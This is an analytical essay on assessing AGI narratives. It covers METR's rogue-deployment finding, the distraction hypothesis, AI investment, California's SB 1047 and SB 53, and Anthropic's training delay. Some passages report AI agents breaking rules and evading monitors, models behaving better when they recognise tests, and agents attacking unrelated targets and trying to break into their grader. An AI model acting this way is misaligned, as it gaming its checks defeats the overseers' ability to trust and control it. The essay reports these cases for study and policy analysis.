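None of this establishes that AI will destroy humanity. A chatbot that writes offensive text is very different from a system with a plan for taking power. METR's finding concerns whether agents could have started a minimal rogue deployment, which would still have to survive, get money and computers, avoid detection and overcome human resistance before it threatened anyone's existence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that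 the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's finding is relevant to the early part of the story. Suppose someone believed there was a 50 per cent chance that AI agents would ever have the ability and motive to start a rogue deployment, and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if they did. Their overall estimate would be 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent. METR says only that agents "plausibly" had both. If this raises the 50 per cent to 80, the overall estimate becomes 1.6 per cent. Even certainty would only double it to 2 per cent, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether a rogue deployment would lead to catastrophe.

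People who worry about catastrophe can answer that researchers are also learning about that step. Researchers can measure how often agents break rules, whether monitors catch them, how long an unauthorised agent could keep running and whether new training methods help. Good results would lower the 2 per cent and bad ones would raise it. Before such agents existed, writers could only argue about these questions. The 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed mostly date from that period or draw on its arguments.

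Each side is right about a different stage of the path to losing control of AI. Researchers can now study the early stages with experiments, but nobody can safely run an experiment in which people permanently lose control. Tests would also be less informative if models learned to recognise them and behaved better during them. A long series of harmless results would be reassuring about systems like those tested, but less so about a much more capable one.

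### Three groups of claims

On this evidence, claims about AGI fall into three groups:

| Group | Claims | State of knowledge in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurable** | AI can do a large share of research tasks; AI speeds up AI development; AI can settle long-standing open problems; AI systems sometimes behave in ways their operators did not intend | Researchers have observations, though some are secret, disputed or limited to tasks that are easy to check |
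| **Open to scenarios** | AI will do most AI research within a few years; the acceleration will continue; companies or governments will slow it down | People can name the main causes and the signs to look for, but plausible outcomes differ widely |
| **Visionary** | AI will improve itself without limit; AI will wipe out humanity; AI will bring an age without disease or scarcity | Current evidence bears on the first steps, and the outcome depends on systems that nobody has built |

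Some claims about automated research are close to becoming measurable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has. Better data could settle whether the company has reached it.

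Scenarios suit the question of whether anyone will slow AI development, because the answer depends on decisions people have not yet made. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI explained how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A forecaster could extend the measured trend, but that would not show whether other companies will agree to slow down.

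It is harder to tell whether runaway self-improvement is still at an early stage. Suppose AI takes 12 months to produce a successor that is twice as capable, and each further doubling takes half as long as the last. The doublings then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, however many there are. This is the singularity in its simplest mathematical form. If each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the last, the limit is ten years. If each takes at least as long as the last, the total has no limit.

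The prediction depends on that ratio and on whether it stays the same. METR's study found that development had sped up once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), reports that the study also found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. But he lists bottlenecks, mistaken estimates and deliberate restraint among the things that could still prove the extrapolation wrong. Cotra says in a subtitle that superintelligence follows within a year only "if acceleration compounds".

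Informed people still disagree widely about the future of AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. It also has a section on the many sceptics. Grunwald recommends interpretation for this kind of disagreement. Unlike in the nanotechnology debate, however, the next year of data should rule out some of these positions.

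Claims can also move from one group to another when someone defines them better. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* took Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", made its terms precise enough to test and worked out what would have to happen first. The author thought the prediction unlikely. Readers who disagree can point to the intermediate step they think is wrong.

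### Which tools fit

To assess measurable claims, technology assessors need evidence about the systems themselves, such as test results, incident investigations and audits by people with access to company data. In Grunwald and Frigo, Grunwald distinguishes three settings for technology assessment: advice to policymakers, public dialogue and engineering. Measurable claims belong partly in engineering, because an assessor who knows how agents evade monitoring can help engineers design better controls. An office like TAB cannot produce evidence about AI systems on its own. Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are in the best position to track how much of their research AI does, but expect them to hesitate to share the numbers with competitors. They suggest common reporting standards and agreements, which governments could help to arrange.

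Interpretation still has some use here, although it cannot replace the measurements. Researchers can use it to examine why OpenAI presents its result in geometry as a "milestone", or what mathematicians will value in their work now that a machine has settled a question that was open for 80 years.

Scenarios suit the middle group. Assessors can describe a future in which the acceleration continues, one in which it stalls and one in which governments intervene, and ask how a parliament should prepare for each. Grunwald's objection to scenarios that run from paradise to extinction is weaker for scenarios covering two or three years, because the range of outcomes is narrower and the causes are better known. Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to wait for different evidence before making different decisions. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can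 respond to changes in the labour market. Citizens should take part too, since they may have views about how fast they want the technology to develop.

The scenarios would need frequent revision. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI changes society before 2030, and the AI Futures Project changed its published dates four times between December 2025 and November 2026. A parliamentary study that takes two years would be out of date by the time it was finished. Grunwald's scheme assigns different methods to successive stages of a technology, but assessors of AI need all of these methods at the same time.

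Interpretation remains the main method for assessing the visionary claims, as it was for Grunwald. Nobody can measure a superintelligence or give a well-supported probability of extinction, and people disagree about the premises. Assessors can explain what the words mean, which values are at stake and why some imagined endings attract so much attention. They should also examine the reasons behind each claim, because a danger may justify precautions before anyone can measure it. They can also state in advance which observations would move a claim out of this group. For runaway self-improvement, repeating METR's study in autumn 2027 would provide one such observation by showing whether the speed-up has grown, levelled off or disappeared.

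## Whether AGI narratives redirect attention, money and policy

The main empirical claim of Grunwald's programme is that visions change the present whether or not they come true, which scholars call a performative effect. The programme does not depend on whether AI will ever improve itself without limit. Researchers can test the claim because it is about cause and effect. Applied to AGI, it says that stories about AGI change at least three things: what the public worries about, where investors put their money, and what governments and companies decide. Any of these effects could occur without the others.

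Bareis and colleagues believe that warnings of catastrophe already shape policy and create political "lock-in effects". Oldenburg and Papyshev write more cautiously that such narratives could narrow the options policymakers consider. Both teams mainly analyse texts, which can show what their writers want people to do, but finding out whether people did it because of the texts requires other evidence.

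### Extinction and everyday harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. The editors' complaint is known as the distraction hypothesis, the hypothesis that because people have limited attention, focusing more on extinction leaves them less for biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords has also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

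Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years and how great the impact would be.

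These are the differences between people who read about existential risks and the control group:

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

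The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The June result implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so the true effect in that experiment probably lay between −0.18 and +0.40, a range that excludes a fall as large as the one in May. The comparison is imperfect, because half of the May participants were British and each May participant rated only one statement about immediate harms, whereas the June participants rated all of them. In every June group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

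The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about present harms. They are weaker evidence about distraction in politics. A participant can give both dangers a ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for biased algorithms. The questions also reminded participants of immediate harms, and an editor or minister may get no such reminder. Participants also answered after reading five headlines, not after years of news coverage. Hoes words the result carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

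*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. It reports that attention to immediate harms did not fall while people discussed existential risk, and in some cases grew. The paper grants that the 2023 British AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but considers this normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of air pollution.

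Rising attention to both topics does not quite refute the hypothesis, because interest in AI overall rose after the release of ChatGPT. Suppose a newspaper went from printing 100 articles a year about AI, 80 of them on present harms, to printing 300, with 180 on present harms. Coverage of present harms would have more than doubled, but its share would have fallen from 80 to 60 per cent. Whether coverage of extinction displaced coverage of present harms depends on what the editors would otherwise have printed in place of the other 120 articles. A researcher could investigate this by looking at the weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023 and comparing newspapers that gave it a lot of space with similar ones that did not.

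### Expected earnings and expected AGI

The claim that AGI narratives redirect money requires that investors put more into AI than they would if they expected only better versions of today's products. Showing that expectations drive AI investment is not enough, because investors in any young industry pay for profits that do not exist yet.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at 500 billion dollars in October 2025, about 25 times its annual revenue of about 20 billion. Current sales alone cannot explain that price. If investors expected revenue to grow fivefold, the price was about five times expected revenue. Chatbots and coding tools might produce that growth without any machine that can do most intellectual work.

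The same ambiguity affects the strongest official evidence. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. It warned that AI financing was growing very fast and becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than 305 billion dollars of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and around 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Earlier that month the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had listed the dangers as overvalued returns, late profits and a loss of public trust, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's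 Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

The Bank's findings support a general version of Grunwald's claim. Companies have already borrowed the money, and the spending has supported economic growth, whether or not the profits arrive. The Bank adds that demand for capital from AI may be helping to push up real interest rates around the world. If so, expectations about AI are raising borrowing costs even for people who have never invested in it. But these expectations concern earnings, and the Bank's figures do not separate investors who expect AGI from those who expect profits from office software.

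AGI comes up in AI companies' dealings with investors. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly wrote a definition of it into an agreement, and Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Belsunces Gonçalves argues on theoretical grounds that the promise of AGI keeps venture capitalists investing, but he does not test this. This evidence does not show how much money these companies would have raised without such promises.

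Philanthropy provides a clearer case, because donors expect no revenue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which called for the six-month pause in 2023, received over 600 million dollars for work on existential risk from AI. That gift is hard to explain without a belief in very powerful AI, but it equals only about one five-hundredth of the value of the year's bond issues by the cloud companies.

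Researchers could use share prices to help isolate the effect of AGI expectations. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the training of its next model. If investors valued the company mainly for its chance of building AGI first, this should have been bad news. Yet the shares rose by about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in the investor newsletter *AI*. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or hoped that the rules Anthropic was proposing would suit it better than its rivals. The shares were also volatile, having been below $83 the week before, so they must have gained around 10 per cent before the announcement. Because one morning's trading is not enough evidence, researchers would need to study many announcements. They would have to compare those that change the likely date of AGI with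 those that change only next year's sales, after subtracting the movement of other AI shares on the same day.

### SB 1047

Bareis and colleagues cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as an example of policy shaped by a catastrophe narrative. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, was one of the bill's sponsors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of dangers including human extinction. The committee wrote that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Bareis and colleagues quote this phrase as evidence of the bill's alarmist framing, but it comes from the committee's summary, not the bill.

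The bill's provisions were more practical. As the committee described them in June 2024, they applied to models that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing power to train. Developers would have to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and assess whether it could cause "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; similar harm from serious crimes that an AI committed on its own; and anything comparably grave. Only the AI that commits crimes on its own resembles the story of a machine out of control. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to do these things and that it was "not science fiction at all".

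Opponents used the distraction hypothesis against the bill. In a letter of 7 August, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren called it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (quoted in CalChamber, 2024). The state's chamber of commerce, which publishes the CalChamber newsletter, also opposed the bill. Legislators still passed it, by 41 votes to 9 in the Assembly, with support from Elon Musk and Anthropic (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024).

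Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) still agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, so the veto was not a simple defeat for the catastrophe narrative. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove equally dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

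Newsom's letter gives only the reasons he was willing to publish. Three members of Congress from Silicon Valley and San Francisco, including Nancy Pelosi, had also joined the campaign against the bill, KQED reported. Newsom opened his argument by boasting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he called its people "stewards and innovators of the future". An interpreter would call this a vision too, and its promise of prosperity may have helped defeat a bill inspired partly by stories of catastrophe.

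SB 1047 did not keep California from legislating on present harms. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). He wrote in his veto letter that over a dozen of the bills he had just signed addressed specific, known risks. Lawmakers might have passed more without the fight over SB 1047, but these bills show that extinction risk did not take up all their attention.

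After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to supply the empirical analysis. According to Wiener's office, in the California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis, their June 2025 report emphasised growing evidence of severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but sets no standard they must meet. The maximum fine is 1 million dollars, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost for a first violation. The new law's definition of catastrophic risk still includes a model that escapes its developer's control.

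The catastrophe narrative therefore had enough influence to get a bill to the governor's desk, but not enough to get it signed. SB 53, a milder version, became law after experts had reported on the evidence. This sequence is consistent with the evidence having made the difference, but also with the industry having accepted SB 53 more readily because it demanded less. Some business groups opposed SB 53 too, but the Senate had passed it 37 to 0.

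### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

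He had given his general reasons for slowing down two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build newer AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. They had also tried to break into the program that graded their work.

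Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026 but not in 2023, when campaigners asked for a pause. He thinks a pause made little sense then because models could not yet act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. He had been working on the risks of AI since 2016 and already knew the stories of catastrophe, so familiarity with them cannot explain why he changed his mind. The evidence about AI systems, which changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, is a more plausible explanation.

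The Hugging Face incident alarmed Amodei because of a forecast that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He concedes that nobody was hurt in the incident itself and that the economic damage was minimal. Someone who had never thought about machines escaping control might have treated it as a software fault. But Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because of another vision, that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

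Commercial and political motives are also possible. In a discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and was using its computers for the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to adopt.

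Another of Anthropic's steps is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. People who fear catastrophe more than Amodei does think Anthropic is doing far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The *AI 2027* forecasters want a pause in AI research as soon as possible and a deal with China. Their response to Amodei's essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls it a step in the right direction, but says it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If they are right, a delay of six weeks does little to reduce the danger, whatever led Anthropic to it.

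### Separating the story from the evidence

Investors, legislators and Amodei had all heard stories about AGI, and all of them could also see AI improving. Their decisions alone do not show whether they were responding to the stories, the evidence or both. The same uncertainty applies to Drexler's assembler, since nobody knows what Congress would have spent on nanotechnology without the idea of the assembler.

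Four situations would have to be compared to close the gap:

| | Little evidence of danger | Strong evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-makers take the story seriously** | Amodei in 2023, who saw no point in a pause | Amodei in 2026, who delayed training |
| **They do not** | Most companies in most industries | Executives who dismissed the story but learned of the same incidents |

Comparing Amodei in 2023 with Amodei in 2026 gives some idea of the effect of the evidence. To find out the effect of the story, a researcher needs to study the executives in the bottom right cell. Every leading AI company learned of the Hugging Face incident at about the same time. If companies whose leaders had always mocked talk of catastrophe tightened their controls as much as Anthropic did, the story made little difference. If only the worried companies reacted, the story made a large difference,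 provided that the companies were otherwise similar.

An experiment could also separate the effect of test results from the effect of a catastrophe story on legislators. Researchers would write four versions of a briefing on AI, with or without test results and with or without the story, and distribute them at random. Hoes and Gilardi varied only the kind of news people read, so their design cannot separate these effects. A single state would provide a small sample. California has 120 legislators, and even if all of them took part, the story would have to change support for a bill by about 18 percentage points for the result to be distinguishable from chance. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and with 700 replies a change of about 7 points would be enough.

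Such an experiment would still miss the slower effect that stories have on which evidence gets produced. People who worried about losing control of AI founded organisations to test for that risk, and their results now persuade people whom the story never convinced. The story and the evidence then both cause the decision, so it makes little sense to ask how much each contributed. It is more useful to ask whether the decision would change if the evidence did.

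Anthropic's delay allows a test of this kind. The company says the delay is meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, and that training will start no earlier than January 2027. It could publish the standard that security and alignment must both meet before training starts, and let the outside evaluators who now work inside the company report whether they meet it. If they don't, Anthropic's choice to wait longer or start training in January anyway will show whether it is basing the decision on evidence.

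## Whether the interpreters are impartial

Interpreters ask what AI companies and campaigners gain from their visions of the future, and the same question applies to the interpreters themselves. They choose which visions to study and sometimes advise governments on how seriously to take them. Grunwald's circle has argued about this influence since the nanotechnology debate.

### Nordmann's case against speculation

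Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected to a pattern in writing on nanotechnology and human enhancement. An author asks what people would "then" have to decide "if" a technology became possible, and ends up treating a remote possibility as something to prepare for now. For example, if doctors could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to killing. Some enthusiasts concluded that people who doubt immortality research today are complicit in murder.

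One of Nordmann's examples shows how much an "if" can leave unspecified. Severely paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. The draft minutes of a workshop stated that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020. If the speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would reach 150 words a minute around 2013. If it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would be only about 22 letters a minute in 2020. The forecast depends on whether growth is assumed to be exponential or linear, and neither assumption gives a date of 2020.

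Nordmann thought that debating speculative futures makes them more credible, even when the participants are horrified by them. He also considered ethical concern a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to change patients' movements and moods.

Grunwald replied in 2010 that visions already influence research and politics, so somebody has to study them. In a later version of the reply, he conceded part of the criticism. He wrote that speculation has a place in thinking about technology, but that scholars must first clarify what knowledge it rests on and should not present their reflections as applied ethics. He preferred to call this work explorative philosophy. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defended speculation more warmly, mainly with computing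 in mind. She argued that it can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

The two men agreed more than their exchange suggests. Nordmann had recommended vision assessment in 2007, citing Grunwald. He wanted assessors to ask how credible a vision is, whether the technology would solve an acknowledged problem, and what the vision reveals about the present. He objected to ethicists who accept a vision's premise and argue about what should follow. *'Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology'* had already suggested that social scientists could study the visionary debate without joining it.

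By 2023 Nordmann and Grunwald had co-written a chapter in *Hermeneutics, History, and Technology* called "Hermeneutic Technology Assessment – Why It Is Needed and What It Might Be". They now agreed publicly that the approach was necessary, but the "might" in their title left its final form open. In the same book, Sand (2023) asked in *The Questions of Hermeneutic TA* whether the approach was compatible with technology assessment's basic commitments, and Borrmann, Coenen and colleagues (2023) presented a continuing debate in *Future Conversations*. People who agree that visions need interpretation can still disagree about how much attention a remote possibility deserves.

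It is hard to judge which predictions about AI are credible. In 2006 Nick Bostrom asked people to consider the possibility of human-level machine intelligence within 50 years. Nordmann called this future "incredible" and compared Bostrom's reasoning to that of creationists, who treat their doctrine as the equal of evolutionary theory because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. He was right that a possibility does not become likely just because nobody can rule it out. But when Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, nine years before Bostrom's period ends. The researchers may be wrong, but people who use credibility to decide which futures deserve attention need to be ready to change their minds.

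A more reliable test, also in Nordmann's paper, is whether people already use a vision to justify research. AGI passes easily, since several companies say they are trying to build it. Assessors who use this test can start work without deciding how likely AGI is.

### People who "do not have a future"

A drawback of Nordmann's test is that it directs assessors to visions that already have funding. Sand (2019) argues in *On "not having a future"* that technology assessors have mostly studied the visions of a small group of highly educated, well-off men from the Northern Hemisphere. He thinks a vision's success depends on its author's social standing as well as its content, and that assessors add to its importance by responding to it.

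Sand illustrates this with an event in Los Angeles in August 1977, when about a thousand enthusiasts met in a museum to hear the physicist Gerard O'Neill present his plans for space colonies. Outside, laid-off workers carried signs that read "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". The workers also had wishes for the future, but only the enthusiasts had a stage and an audience of decision-makers.

Sand distinguishes five things people might mean when they say that someone does not have a future:

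1. The person will not live long. Sand sets this meaning aside.
2. The person lacks the education to anticipate what a technology may bring.
3. The person has lost hope that their wishes will come true.
4. The person has no comprehensive vision of a technological society, such as Drexler's or Kurzweil's.
5. The person has a vision but cannot get policymakers to listen.

Sand thinks the fourth meaning is misleading, because someone who wants a secure job also has a view of the future, in which work matters more than technical progress. Such wishes can have large political effects. Up to 100,000 people joined the protests against Stuttgart 21, the rebuilding of a German railway station. The Greens, who opposed the project, then replaced the conservatives in government, although construction continued.

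The best-known AGI futures also come from people with high standing. Kurzweil, Altman, Amodei and Andreessen have all founded, led or financed technology companies, and a former OpenAI employee led the writing of *AI 2027*. Interpreters can reinforce this imbalance through their choice of texts. Barkett compared essays by two American chief executives, Oldenburg and Papyshev took all three of their manifestos from the American debate, and Bareis and colleagues included only papers in English. These prominent examples are not a representative sample. A researcher could assess the imbalance better by collecting every text on AGI that a parliament cites in a year and recording where the authors live and work.

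A translator who wants to keep earning a living may have no opinion about superintelligence. She will not appear in a study of AGI narratives because she has not written one. Altman was guessing what people like her will want when he remarked that nobody wishes to be a lamplighter.

Sand's argument shows that the debate leaves out questions such as who will own the AI systems and whether she will share in the profits, though it does not refute forecasts that AI will take over her work. It also shows a limit to the independence of parliamentary assessors. They draw their own conclusions, but members of parliament choose the topics and are more likely to choose a vision with famous supporters.

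Inviting more people to workshops on the future would help only partly. Sand warns that organisers may press participants who value something else to imagine a high-tech society, and he defends people's right to leave the matter to experts. Having more visions also makes it harder to choose between them, and participants may be frustrated when theirs never come true.

### Putting the questions to sceptics

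In Grunwald and Frigo, Grunwald accepts that technology assessment began in the West, but adds that an idea from Europe or the United States is not automatically narrow-minded. By the same reasoning, nobody should dismiss a forecast of AGI just because it comes from Silicon Valley. Interpreters should also examine sceptical pictures of AI as closely as promises and warnings. Oldenburg and Papyshev did so by including the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), but most of the studies discussed so far concentrate on people who expect AGI.

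The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer one sceptical picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations take time to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they still argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive.

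The other picture is the call to attend to present harms, which the editors of *Nature* and the members of DAIR have made in different ways. Nordmann's argument about scarce ethical concern was an early version. Supporters of this call say less about the future, but they have to assume something about it when they decide what can wait.

Grunwald's questions about authors, purposes, values and assumptions produce roughly these answers:

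| | AI as a normal technology | Harms in the here and now |
|---|---|---|
| **Who promotes it?** | Academic computer scientists, two of them known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI | Researchers and campaigners who study existing harms, and some journal editors |
| **What do they value?** | Continuity, human control, and institutions that can learn | Justice for people whom AI already harms, and accountability |
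| **What do they fear?** | Drastic measures that concentrate power | Companies that talk about the future to escape blame for the present |
| **What do they assume?** | AI will change society at something like the pace of earlier technologies | Later dangers can wait, or will resemble present ones |
| **What would count against it?** | Most organisations reorganise around AI within a few years | A severe new kind of harm arrives with little warning |

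The comparison with electricity rests on good historical evidence, but expecting AI to follow the same course assumes that all else is equal. Kurzweil also projected a historical pattern into the future, though his was acceleration and Narayanan and Kapoor's is slow adoption. Interpreters who ask why Kurzweil found acceleration attractive should ask the same about slow adoption. A reader who dislikes sudden change may prefer the slow version for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

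The *Missing quadrant* essay describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. A supporter might call this learning from events, while an opponent might call it rescuing a theory. Either description could also fit the *AI 2027* forecasters, who keep changing their dates. An impartial interpreter would judge both responses to newer evidence by the same standard.

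Supporters of the here-and-now view often rely on the distraction hypothesis, for which Hoes and Gilardi found little support. Researchers who study present harms also compete for grants and publicity with those who study extinction, so they too have a stake in what the public worries about. They are closer to the protesters outside the museum in Los Angeles, but many are academics speaking for other people, so Sand's question about who gets heard applies to them too.

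Interpreters have some professional interest in continuing to treat AI as a subject about which little is known, because Grunwald gives their method priority where reliable knowledge is missing. Organisations that test AI models have the opposite incentive. Both interests are reasons to let outsiders check how each group classifies its evidence.

### The honest broker and the advocate

Grunwald's ideal of the honest broker comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An honest broker widens the range of options for decision-makers, whereas an issue advocate promotes one option. In Grunwald and Frigo, Grunwald compares assessors to mapmakers, who show several routes and describe what travellers would find on each. When a politician or company claims there is no alternative, an assessor can expose the claim as biased by presenting one.

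Assessors can hold values and still meet this ideal. In *Transformative Wissenschaft als honest broker?*, Grunwald (2018) answered two critics, Sebastian Strunz and Erik Gawel, who thought that scientists promoting a decentralised energy supply could not claim to be honest brokers. Grunwald replied that scientists might favour such a supply because it spreads economic power more evenly or copes better with a blackout. Opponents can examine and reject these reasons, so he thinks it is wrong to treat the arguments as lobbying. He does require scientists to state their values openly, give reasons and remain willing to doubt their own position.

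Grunwald's distinction between arguments and interests is useful but hard to apply, because lobbyists also give reasons. An energy company, for example, can make a good argument about blackouts. An observer can learn more from how advisers treat an argument that hurts their own side. Honest brokers would include it in their report, even if they also explained why it did not persuade them.

The advice from Bareis and colleagues that policymakers need not prioritise existential risk looks closer to advocacy. A broker could have given a parliament at least four options: relying on existing rules, paying for independent tests of AI systems, preparing emergency plans, and seeking an international agreement to slow development. The broker would have explained what each would cost and what would have to be true to justify it. A member who thought catastrophe very unlikely might reject the slowdown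 but still support the tests. The review gave Bareis and colleagues no means of comparing these options.

They could answer that Grunwald allows scientists to take a position, and that critics can check their published list of papers. A parliament that had heard only warnings of extinction would also benefit from hearing an objection. But these arguments would justify a critical contribution to the debate, not an overall assessment of it.

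### Exposing weak premises

Interpreters have a good defence against the charge that criticism makes them partisan. Grunwald tells Frigo that the arguments about options can favour some over others, so a broker does not have to present them all as equally good. If a paper moves from today's AI to superintelligence without explaining how one becomes the other, members of parliament should know. An assessor who left out this gap to appear neutral would give them worse advice.

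The defence works only if assessors look for gaps in every side's arguments. Suppose two rival pictures of AI each have ten arguments in their favour, four of which are bad. An assessor who examines only the first picture will correctly reject four of its arguments. Parliament then sees six arguments for one picture and ten for the other, although each has six good ones. The report therefore misleads Parliament about how the two pictures compare, even though all its criticisms are accurate.

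Researchers could test whether readers apply the checklist from Bareis and colleagues impartially. They might collect 20 texts that predict AGI or catastrophe and 20 that reject such predictions, and remove the authors' names. Two readers, one who expects AGI soon and one who does not, would then separately apply the questions to all 40. The questions would need changes first, because they require authors to justify claims of rapid progress but not claims of slow progress. Removing the names would not make the readers impartial, because they would often guess which side a text was on. But if each reader found more faults in the texts they disagreed with, the researchers could measure the difference and examine the passages that caused it.
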